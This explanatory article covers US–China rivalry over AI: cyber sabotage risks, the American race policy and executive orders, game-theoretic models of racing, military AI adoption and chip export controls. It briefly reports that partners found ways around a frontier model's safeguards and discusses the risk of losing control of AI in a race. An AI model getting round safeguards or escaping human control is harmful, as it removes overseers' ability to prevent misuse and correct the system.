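# Geopolitical rivalry, AI development and the disruption of rival economies and societies

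## Rivalry between states over AI and the meaning of disruption

Geopolitical rivalry over artificial intelligence (AI) is the competition between states to build, control and use AI systems for national advantage. The United States and China are the main competitors. Both governments support their own AI industries, and each restricts the other's access to some of the parts and materials those industries need. Rival states can also harm one another more directly, by switching off power, withholding supplies or interfering in elections. Attackers can use AI to cause this kind of harm, and a society that relies on AI gives them a new target.

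### The rivals and what they compete for

JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes AI as a two-country race in which the U.S. government is betting on frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, and the advanced chips that run them. China also competes at that level, but it puts more weight on spreading cheap, good-enough models through its own economy and selling them abroad. The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026), the group of agencies that includes the CIA, judged in its annual threat assessment that China is the most capable competitor and aims to displace the United States as the leader in AI by 2030.

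AI counts as economic power because it can speed up work and invention in many industries at once. It counts as military power partly because armed forces already use it. According to the same assessment, they have relied on it in recent conflicts to help choose targets and speed up decisions, and it could also help them design weapons and run cyber operations. Much of the same hardware serves both purposes, so a government is not much reassured when a rival says a new data centre is for civilian use.

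Some people hold the stronger view that states are in an AI race, competing to reach more powerful AI first, and that the order in which they get there matters greatly. The goal is usually taken to be artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that does most mental work at least as well as skilled people. Order might matter because AGI could speed up AI research, which could turn a short lead into a permanent one. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, take that possibility seriously but doubt that the United States and China are both racing. They argue that China does not talk or act in public like a state trying to reach AGI first. The United States has also let some advanced chips go to China, which is odd behaviour if it is racing. Their evidence concerns public conduct, so it cannot rule out a secret Chinese programme.

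Russia, Iran and North Korea are relevant here mainly because they attack foreign computer systems. The U.S. Intelligence Community lists all three, along with China, as threats to American networks. It rates China as the most active and persistent threat, and Russia as also highly capable. Iran has damaged weaker opponents such as Albania, but struggled to defend itself against Israeli cyberattacks during the twelve-day war of 2025. North Korea hacks largely for money. This American assessment leaves out hacking by the United States itself.

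### The security dilemma

States that want only to be safe can still end up in a contest of this kind. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) is a classic account of why. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe, and they respond in kind. For example, a state that builds a navy to protect its shipping also gains the means to cut off other countries' trade. Whatever it intends, those countries then have reason to build ships of their own.

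On Jervis's account, the strongest driver of the dilemma is the harm a state would suffer if it held back and its rival did not. A state that could survive being cheated can wait and see. His example is the American argument over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country could live with a Soviet lead, while supporters thought such a lead would make catastrophe all but certain. The AI race view resembles the supporters' position. A government that believes coming second means permanent subordination will see restraint as reckless, and may race against a rival that is not racing.

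Jervis argued that the security dilemma eases when states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. That is hard with AI, because a model that finds flaws in software can help its owner repair them and an intruder exploit them. Rendall and colleagues point out that governments can count aircraft and missiles but have only rough measures of what an AI system can do, so two rivals may disagree about who is ahead.

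Rivalry pushes states to build and deploy AI sooner. It also gives them a reason to regulate it lightly. This argument is familiar in American politics, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes and criticizes it.

Faster deployment in turn gives rivals more to attack. Each bank, hospital or grid operator that builds AI into its work adds to the attack surface, the points at which an adversary could damage or interfere with a system, an economy or a society. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged in a forecast to 2027 that the spread of AI through the country's technology "almost certainly" gives adversaries more to exploit. It singled out critical infrastructure, meaning services whose failure quickly harms a population, such as power, water, telecoms, transport and payments.

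In *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, CISA in the United States and ASD's ACSC in Australia warn that an AI model of an industrial process can drift away from how the plant behaves, and that AI can lead to a safety step being bypassed. Operational technology means computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and freezers. Both faults can occur without an attacker, though an attacker might well exploit either. These warnings are officials' judgements about risk, not measurements of how many attacks AI has made possible.

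Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, join the two directions into one loop. Their model is a causal diagram without numbers, which they offer as a first step towards a simulation. A country builds AI capacity from specialised chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers. When a rival's AI starts to look threatening, the country invests more in each of these inputs, which gives the rival a reason to damage them. The diagram applies equally to the rival. It also implies that an attacker could stop a country's AI without targeting it directly, by striking the electricity or water supply, because the chips need power to run and water for cooling.

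### Spying, theft, sabotage and economic coercion

People often use "attack" for any hostile act between states, even one that doesn't disrupt the victim's services, so we need to distinguish four kinds of act.

- Spying takes information and leaves the system working.
- Theft takes money or something else of value, such as a trade secret.
- Sabotage damages a system or stops it working, as in the attacks on European food refrigeration in autumn 2026.
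- Economic coercion withholds goods, services or access to a market in order to put pressure on another country.

Only sabotage and economic coercion are disruption in the strict sense, because they stop people from doing what they would otherwise do. Gabbard (2026) made much the same distinction in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, her testimony to the US Senate as Director of National Intelligence. She said that hostile states and criminal groups break into American networks to collect intelligence, to "create options for future disruption" and to make money. She did not list coercion, presumably because it does not require breaking into a network.

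North Korea is the clearest example of a state that steals. Gabbard estimated that it probably stole $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, which helps pay for its weapons. The owners lost a great deal, but the thefts did not disrupt other people's lives.

Real operations often mix the categories. In March 2026 a hacking group linked to Iran claimed to have erased 200,000 systems at an American medical technology company and taken 50 terabytes of its data, which would be both sabotage and theft. In a ransomware attack, criminals lock a victim's computers and demand payment, so the effect is sabotage but the motive is the same as in theft.

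Spying can also prepare the way for sabotage. In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, Buchanan (2017) used case studies and documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former American intelligence contractor, to argue that breaking into foreign networks has great defensive value, and that two states that mean each other no harm but do not trust each other will often find it prudent. A review in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, gives the other half of the argument, that developing a cyber weapon against a state requires getting into its networks beforehand. The same break-in can therefore serve defensive or offensive purposes, and a defender who discovers it may be unable to tell which.

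The more threatening version is called pre-positioning, which means gaining hidden access to a rival's systems in peacetime so that they could be disrupted in a crisis. It is like a cleaner secretly copying a house key and keeping the copy. Nothing is missing and the lock still works, but the householder is less safe. The U.S. Intelligence Community believes that China and Russia are both continuing to pre-position against the United States.

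Economic coercion usually depends on a choke point, a product or service that many need but few suppliers control, so that withholding it gives leverage. Governments commonly use choke points through export controls, which ban the sale of certain goods abroad or require a license for it. Advanced chips are an obvious candidate because only a few regions make them.

Frontier AI may be becoming another good that states can withhold to coerce others. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that access to frontier models is now part of a country's cyber defence, and that another state's export decision can take it away. The country's defenders would then lack tools that attackers still had. A government may also withhold goods to slow a rival down, without making any demand. That is closer to denial than to coercion, but it still disrupts the rival's economy.

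### Where societies are exposed

Discussions of disruption return to eight broad targets.

| Attack surface | How a rival could disrupt it |
|---|---|
| Power and water | Intruders could shut down or damage the operational technology that runs substations, pumps and treatment works. |
| Telecoms and transport | A rival could cut cables, jam satellite signals or disable control systems, so that calls fail and goods stop moving. |
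| Food | A stoppage in refrigeration, processing or ordering could spoil stock and leave shops short. |
| Finance | An attack on payment systems could leave people with money in the bank and no way to spend it. |
| Supply of chips and minerals | A government could refuse to license exports of materials or parts that few other countries produce. |
| Elections and public information | A state could tamper with voting systems or run an influence operation, a covert effort by a state or its agents to change what another population believes or how it votes. |
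| Data centres | A physical strike, a power cut or an intrusion could stop the AI and online services that run there. |
| Software shared by many firms | An attacker who corrupts one widely used program could reach every organisation that installs it. |

These targets depend on one another. A long power cut also stops freezers, card payments and data centres, which is one reason officials worry so much about electricity. Official attention to the threats is uneven. The American threat assessment of 2026 covers attacks on infrastructure but omits disinformation, as Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) points out. The omission is not evidence that the danger to elections has passed.

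Victims of sabotage usually know what has broken well before they know who broke it. Attribution means establishing who carried out an attack and on whose behalf, and a victim may identify the attacker without learning who was behind it. Governments do sometimes reach firm conclusions. RUSI, a London defence institute, reports in *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* that the head of the NCSC blamed hostile states for three-quarters of cyberattacks on British infrastructure. But the U.S. Intelligence Community finds many countries more willing to use deniable methods short of war, including sabotage. Export controls rarely pose this problem, because the government that imposes them has to publish the rules.

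An attack can also cause spillover, which is damage to parties the attacker did not aim at, as when someone cuts a neighbour's telephone line in a quarrel and the whole street loses its service. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses the word in nearly the same way, for harm that reaches people with no direct part in the activity that caused it. NCSC's *Risk facing UK widely underestimated* includes a British example, in which criminals seeking money attacked Synnovis, a supplier to the National Health Service, and the public suffered significant effects.

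Whether all this favours the attacker depends on the offence–defence balance, which is whether a given effort achieves more for the attacker or for the defender. If a cheap bolt cutter opens every bicycle lock on sale, thieves have the advantage, but a new lock that takes an hour to cut would give owners the advantage. Jervis asked whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar that its rival spends on attack. When defence is cheaper, states can protect themselves without frightening each other much, and arms races tend to settle down.

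AI could move this balance either way, though some early evidence suggests that it helps defenders. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, studied Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of large American technology firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model for finding flaws in software. Compared with Chinese and Russian firms without access, the American firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and they repaired reported flaws as quickly as before. Defenders found many more flaws before anyone used them, so the share exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, but the number exploited did not change.

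The result may not hold for weaker defenders. Large technology firms can repair their own products quickly, but many essential services run old equipment that is hard to update. The NCSC expects that by 2028 attackers will probably use AI to exploit known flaws in such equipment at scale across critical infrastructure. Mosk concludes that restricting the model also opened a gap in software security between firms in different countries, so a measure meant to protect American software left Chinese and Russian firms relatively less secure.

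## The American policy of winning an AI race

Since July 2025, the United States government has had an official policy of winning an AI race against China. Officials have used it to argue for lighter regulation, faster construction of data centres and quicker military adoption of AI. Supporters disagree about what winning would mean, and critics doubt that China is pursuing the same goal.

### How the race became policy

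American fears of losing an AI race to China date from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS soon sponsored an article in The Atlantic that called the contest at least as consequential as the space race.

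In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, set up by Congress and chaired by former Google head Eric Schmidt, warned that the United States was not ready. It asked for more federal research money, a five-fold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the military and AI companies, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration imposed broad controls on chips and equipment in 2022.

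After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, some of Biden's officials came to believe that AGI would arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever built it first would dominate permanently. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI, after the wartime effort that built the first atomic bomb. Rendall and colleagues cite the recommendation as evidence that many Americans now believe a race is under way.

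President Trump kept the idea of a race but based a different policy on it. On his first day in office, in January 2025, he revoked Biden's executive order on AI. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said R1 showed that Trump was right to revoke the order, because it had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same".

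The AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. It declares that America is in a race for global dominance in AI and relies on private companies to win. Some of Trump's advisers reject the premise behind a Manhattan-style programme. One of them, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction".

An audit in the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) found that by 27 August 2026 the administration had completed seven of the plan's 103 recommendations and partly carried out 54. Work continued on nine more, and the audit could not verify the other 33 from public evidence. The audit defined "completed" generously, to mean that an agency had produced a public output such as guidance or a new programme. The record is weaker for recommendations that depend on construction, money from Congress or agreement with companies and foreign governments.

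### The executive order that Trump postponed

In spring 2026 Anthropic's flaw-finding model, Mythos, led officials to draft an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. Developers could choose to give the government access to their most capable models up to 90 days before release, so that defenders could repair flaws first. The draft expressly ruled out a licensing requirement. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) considered the proposal about as mild as a serious response could be. They also accepted that it had a drawback, because participating companies would release their models later than others.

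Trump planned to sign the order on 21 May, but the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," Trump told reporters, adding that he did not want to get in the way of that lead. Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, had called Trump that morning. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies both build advanced models, made similar calls. Sacks reportedly feared that voluntary review would turn into licensing, slow American developers and let China take the lead.

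Trump therefore used competition with China to justify the delay, but it is less certain that this competition caused it. Nextgov/FCW's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) cites unnamed people who said that several chief executives could not attend the ceremony. Another source said that Trump "just hates regulation". Sacks's argument appealed to both that dislike and the fear of China, so outsiders cannot easily tell which persuaded Trump.

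Trump signed the order on 2 June, after a twelve-day delay. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) found it nearly identical to the leaked draft. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, identifies two notable changes. The responsible agencies must also consult the Secretary of Commerce, and the government gets early access to new models for up to 30 days instead of up to 90. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days.

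The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework. More than five weeks after that deadline, a coalition of advocates used ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) to ask Trump to publish the framework. Without its text, outsiders could not tell what companies had agreed to or how officials chose the "trusted partners" who receive a model early.

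Rivalry can also be a reason to restrict AI, since an administration that wants American developers to move quickly may still want to keep their most dangerous products from other countries. According to the Wilson Center, the administration temporarily limited foreigners' access to Anthropic's new system in June, after the company's partners reported ways around its safeguards. The White House had already stopped Anthropic from offering Mythos to more companies, according to press reports that Kahn cites.

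On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed the Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that the companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary, although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* says the White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

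Trump announced the accord while rejecting calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). His administration had also considered a more formal arrangement at home. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* describes a stalled draft order for an industry self-regulatory organisation that would oversee the companies building the most advanced models.

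### What supporters mean by winning

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made one of the best-known arguments for racing in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected the Chinese Communist Party to recognize the importance of AGI, and wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake". He wanted the United States to spend a trillion dollars on computing and energy.

Aschenbrenner also answered the objection that racing is unsafe. "A healthy lead gives us room to maneuver," he wrote, because only a country well ahead of its rivals can pause to work on alignment, which means making AI pursue the goals its developers intend, without falling behind. On this view, the United States should race now so that it can be careful later and negotiate international safety rules from a strong position.

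Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it builds powerful AI first. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed that a group of allied countries develop AI quickly and restrict their rivals' access to important chips. Once they were far enough ahead to set terms, the allies would offer authoritarian countries a share of AI's economic benefits in return for becoming liberal democracies. Countries that refused would face a better-armed coalition.

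Sacks defines winning in more commercial terms, as when "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's", from chips to applications. That kind of win is never final, because customers can change suppliers. His definition also leads him to a different policy from Amodei, who wants tighter chip controls. Sacks would rather have Chinese AI systems run on American chips than give China a reason to make its own.

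All three men want the United States to stay ahead, but only Aschenbrenner and Amodei make getting there first central to their case. According to Kahn, Sacks sees the contest as possibly existential, so he may believe in both a race to get there first and a race for market share. The difference matters for safety rules, because a 30-day delay is a serious loss if a short lead can become permanent, but a modest one if the countries are competing for market share over the next decade.

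### Who gains from the argument

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors have studied how technology companies use the race to get what they want from government, and one of the four wrote the Transformer article, which presents much of their evidence. In 2018, after a scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave the country behind China. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz said that SB 1047, a Californian bill to require safety testing of powerful AI models, would let China take the lead.

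OpenAI's comments on the Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and linked it to every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. In 2017, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

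People have also profited from the argument more directly. Scale AI, which prepares data for AI developers, won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, while its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, was urging Congress to respond to China. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund soon after publishing his essay. It invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres, and reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. The AI Now Institute, a research institute that opposes much of the industry's agenda, calls the framing "a critical asset for US AI firms" in *AI Arms Race 2.0*.

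This evidence shows that companies had self-interested reasons to promote the race, but it doesn't show that they were wrong about it. Transformer acknowledges that some advocates are sincere. It also discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, paid for some of the research and fellowships that shaped Biden's policy, so it is not a detached observer.

The companies also want different things. Anthropic favours stricter chip controls, but Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls them misguided. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the review system that Musk and Zuckerberg lobbied against in May. The race argument has been useful to all of them because people who accept it can still be persuaded to support almost any policy.

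The claim that China is racing to AGI can be checked more directly against the country's AI strategy and its companies' stated goals. Transformer points out that China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI and concentrates on using AI across industry. Several Chinese chief executives say they want to build AGI, but their companies have far less money than their American competitors.

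The case for deregulation needs more than a Chinese race. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* identifies three assumptions behind it, all of which the article rejects:

- A technological lead lasts long enough to be worth having.
- Regulation slows developers down substantially.
- The extra speed does more for national security than the safety oversight it replaces.

The article disputes the idea of a lasting lead, saying that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. That is a strong point, although the figures date from 2025 and similar test scores can hide differences in practical ability. Its argument that good regulation often helps innovation relies on the history of environmental standards for cars, which is a looser comparison. Even Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported a 90-day wait before release, concede that it slows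 a developer down.

### Three dangers of racing

Rendall and colleagues argue that even a state that cares mainly about its own power should be wary of an AI race. At most one side can win, and it might not be the United States. If China is not already racing and American pressure causes it to start, the policy will have created the competitor it was meant to beat.

They also think a race would make war more likely. Each side would hurry to automate its forces, leaving leaders less time to think in a crisis, and a weaker nuclear power might be tempted to let machines make launch decisions. A state that expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage might attack first. They also see reasons to doubt this, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as science fiction, and neither the United States nor China would readily attack a country with nuclear weapons.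 But the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and many of the most advanced chips come from Taiwan, which the two countries could already fight over.

The new danger, in their view, is that people lose control of AI altogether. AGI is quicker to develop without much attention to safety, so a close race rewards whoever takes less care. The race also encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the two countries to share safety research. Schmidt and Wang, two prominent advocates of American leadership in AI, themselves warned in a 2025 paper with the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks that officials who feared falling behind might tolerate "a double-digit risk of losing control".

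Rendall and colleagues find two main gaps in Aschenbrenner's plan to use a lead in AI for safety work. He seemed to assume that the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack, and could then pressure or disarm Beijing without unacceptable losses. He also assumed that a government in the lead would choose to slow down. They see little sign that the Trump administration would. Its treatment of the May order partly supports this view, because Trump described the American lead as a reason to avoid a delay rather than as something that allowed for one.

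### A two-state game

A simple game shows why intelligent people can reach opposite conclusions about the same rivalry. Two states each choose once between caution and racing, without knowing the other's choice. The payoffs below are invented, and higher is better. State A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | State B is cautious | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| **State A is cautious** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
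| **State A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let *p* be the probability that B is cautious. If A is cautious, it gets 4 when B is cautious and nothing when B races, so on average it gets 4*p*. If A races, it gets 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) on average, which equals 1 + 2*p*. Caution is at least as good as racing when 4*p* ≥ 1 + 2*p*, which means *p* is at least one half. A state should therefore race unless it trusts its rival enough to be cautious. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but may each be tempted to chase a hare.

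If the lone racer's payoff rises from 3 to 5 and the other payoffs stay the same, racing is worth 5*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*. That is 1 more than the 4*p* from not racing, whatever B is likely to do. Both states therefore race and get 1 each, although they would get 4 each if neither raced. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a term RAND researchers used in the title of a 2025 paper on the race to AGI.

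Between these two cases, the trust a state needs in its rival to justify caution rises quickly. If the lone racer gets 3.5, the rival must be at least two-thirds likely to be cautious. At 4, caution can only match racing, and only if the rival is certain to be cautious. The choice therefore depends mainly on whether a state values winning alone more than a world in which both sides are careful.

People who expect a decisive first-mover advantage see the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, because racing alone has a very high payoff if AGI lets its first owner dominate for good. People who expect leads to vanish within months put that payoff lower, which makes the race a stag hunt. Rendall and colleagues report the same division among scholars of war. Some fear that superintelligence could find and destroy a rival's nuclear submarines. James Fearon, a political scientist, argues that countermeasures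 would defeat such attempts, and others think spies would soon erase any lead.

Evidence that China is not racing raises *p*, which can make caution the better choice in the stag hunt but not in the prisoner's dilemma, where a state should race whether or not its rival does. This may be why people who believe in decisive advantage are not always persuaded by the fact that China's main AI strategy never mentions AGI.

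In the stag hunt, mistaken fear alone can set off the security dilemma, because two governments will both race if each expects the other to. This is partly why Ó hÉigeartaigh has called the story of a race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction."

The risk of losing control of AI would also change the payoffs. Suppose winning alone is worth 5, but the winner has a 40% chance of losing control of its AI and ending up with nothing. The expected payoff falls to 3, and the game becomes a stag hunt again. So someone can accept that AGI would bring lasting dominance and still reject racing if they think the risk is high enough.

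The game leaves a lot out. Real governments choose repeatedly, and the threat of later retaliation can keep rivals cautious even in a prisoner's dilemma. That threat would be weak against a state that expected to win permanently. Governments can also inspect, bargain and reach agreements, and they do not control everything their companies do.

### Who is paying for the race

Private companies pay for most American AI development. If national rivalry were driving it, one might expect the government to pay, as it did for the Manhattan Project. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer. Microsoft has invested $13 billion in OpenAI, about seven times the 2024 request. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, says American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on new data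 centres. Even $200 billion would be more than a hundred times the Pentagon's 2024 request.

The comparison is rough because it uses a budget request rather than actual spending, and the Pentagon may also buy AI through other programmes. Palantir, a software company that supplies armed forces, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. But no plausible correction would make the Pentagon the main source of the money.

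Companies would probably have spent most of this money anyway. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic compete for customers and staff, and would still have reason to do so if China had no AI industry. The government's measures to speed up construction have also had little time to work. The Wilson Center's audit describes the situation at the end of August 2026.

| Area | What the government did | What had come of it |
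|---|---|---|
| Permits | It opened a fast-track federal process to data centres. | At least two projects had joined, with no proof yet of shorter waits. |
| Federal land | The Energy Department chose four sites for a first round. | The audit found no completed data centre. |
| Electricity | It offered about $1.9 billion for better transmission, and regulators told grid operators to justify or reform their connection rules. | The audit found no proof of new capacity or faster connections. |
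| Procurement | It negotiated access to commercial AI for federal agencies. | Agencies could buy AI more easily, but there was little evidence that they bought it better. |
| Exports | It created a programme to sell packages of American AI abroad. | Companies had sent 78 applications, and officials had not named a priority package. |

None of this could have caused much of the earlier spending. It may matter more later, since industry leaders including Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella describe energy as a growing bottleneck. A company that can fund a data centre but cannot connect it to the grid would gain a great deal from a quicker decision.

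The effect of lighter regulation on investment is harder to assess because it depends on what companies expect. In December 2025 Trump ordered a review of state AI laws that his administration might challenge, and in January the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge them in court. Congress had considered but not passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Companies may invest more when they expect fewer rules, but the audit does not estimate how much of their spending depends on that expectation. Rivalry may also attract private investors who share Aschenbrenner's view of where the contest is heading. The race argument has had a clearer effect on rules and public statements than on total spending.

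### Military adoption and the dispute with Anthropic

The policy affects the speed of AI adoption most directly in the military. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*. On 5 June Trump signed a memorandum telling the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI even faster. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) promises "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". It also says that earlier administrations slowed adoption with bureaucracy while competitors kept deploying their own military AI.

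Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets the memorandum as a shift in priority from cautious governance to rapid adoption. The memorandum replaces Biden's directive on the same subject and gives agencies 120 days to revise their buying procedures so that soldiers and analysts can use the newest models from several suppliers. The Pentagon also had to update its main policy on autonomous weapons within 90 days. The memorandum still requires testing, forbids unlawful surveillance and holds commanders responsible for how their forces use AI.

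The memorandum also deals with suppliers that try to control how the government uses their products. The Pentagon had been in dispute with Anthropic over the company's restrictions on military use of its models. The memorandum does not name Anthropic, but it directs agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system on which American forces depend.

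As far as the law allows, agencies must also end contracts with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policy. They can grant exceptions for up to a year at a time. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), expects the memorandum's principles to become contract requirements and advises suppliers to watch for them. A company that wants military business will therefore find it harder to keep a veto over particular uses. The government reasonably worries that a supplier could switch off a system in wartime, but the same clause weakens a check that could slow a careless deployment.

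Using several suppliers protects the military if one fails or withdraws, but it also gives an adversary more companies and systems to attack. Under the memorandum, officials have 120 days to draw up baseline security practices for AI, the same deadline as the agencies revising their procedures to buy it faster. The practices then need a further review before publication, so the armed forces could be installing new models before the practices are in place.

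## American chip controls and China's AI programme

The United States restricts the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. It introduced large-scale restrictions in October 2022, and has since tightened them, relaxed them and tightened them again. Under these controls, China has built up its own chip industry and trained models that need less computing power. Specialists disagree about whether China is racing to AGI and how far the controls have held it back.

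### Why advanced chips are a choke point

Training a frontier model can take tens of thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. The world depends on a few companies at each stage of making those chips. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures Nvidia's best ones. TSMC needs lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines for the finest patterns. Two Korean companies and an American one make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data.

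*The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026) found near monopolies at every layer of the AI supply chain and concluded that no state except the United States and China could realistically secure independent access to all the layers.

Under its foreign direct product rules, the United States also claims authority over certain products made abroad with American technology or software. TSMC uses American equipment, so a chip it makes in Taiwan may need an American license before it can go to China.

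### What the controls forbade

The October 2022 rules restricted sales to China of certain advanced chips, items for use in supercomputers, and equipment for making advanced chips, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New export controls on advanced computing and semiconductor manufacturing items to China*. Americans also needed a license to help Chinese factories produce such chips. The rules therefore made it harder for China to buy advanced chips or learn to make its own.

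The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, wrote in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that the purpose of its controls was to keep China from obtaining technologies that would modernize its armed forces. The Bureau's rules made no demand of Beijing, so they served to deny China technology more than to coerce it.

The first version of the controls left a large gap because it covered only chips that were both fast and quick to exchange data with one another. Nvidia therefore sold China models with slower connections, including the H800. The Bureau closed that gap in October 2023. Nvidia then designed the H20, which was much slower at calculation but still good at inference, meaning running a finished model to answer users.

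In December 2024 the Bureau added 140 organisations to its trade blacklist, the Entity List (Friedman and O'Casey, 2024, *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*). It also placed new controls on high-bandwidth memory and more kinds of chipmaking equipment. In January 2025, just before Biden left office, it issued a rule that would have required licenses to export advanced chips almost anywhere, with exceptions for countries and companies that accepted security conditions.

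### The H20 and H200 decisions

The Trump administration said it would not enforce Biden's worldwide rule. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20 would need a license, which in practice stopped sales. It reversed that decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

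After meeting Xi Jinping later that year, Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, which calculates roughly six times as fast as the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. Officials had previously refused licenses for such chips by default, but would now consider each application on its merits.

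The conditions, set out in the Federal Register, capped shipments of a chip to China and Macau at half the volume sold for use in the United States. Buyers also had to screen their own customers so that banned organisations could not use the chips remotely. The chips had to pass through the United States for independent testing, and the government charged a 25 per cent tariff on them there.

Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that about 600,000 H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Several large internet companies had each obtained only about 10,000.

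Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter ending 25 October 2026. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping them. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

### Smuggling, rented chips and the November 2026 rule

Chinese companies can get round the controls in two ways. Middlemen can buy chips in a third country and smuggle them into China, which is illegal. A Chinese company can also rent computing time from a data centre in another country, such as Malaysia. The controls traditionally applied to shipping chips, so a company that used them over the internet often broke no rule.

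Both practices became a scandal in November 2026 involving Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power and was a partner of Nvidia. American officials were examining whether it had diverted chips to China. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, resigned after reports of an affair with a woman who had worked there. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said that four agencies had wanted to blacklist Megaspeed but the Commerce Department had not.

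Megaspeed says it complies with the law. *Jensen Huang tells Congress 'national security must set the boundaries'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Huang said the company did not divert chips to China. According to *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* (CBS News, 2026), Huang had been certain for years that no Nvidia chips were reaching China illegally, but in nearly 12 hours of questioning on 1 December he mostly said he did not know or could not recall.

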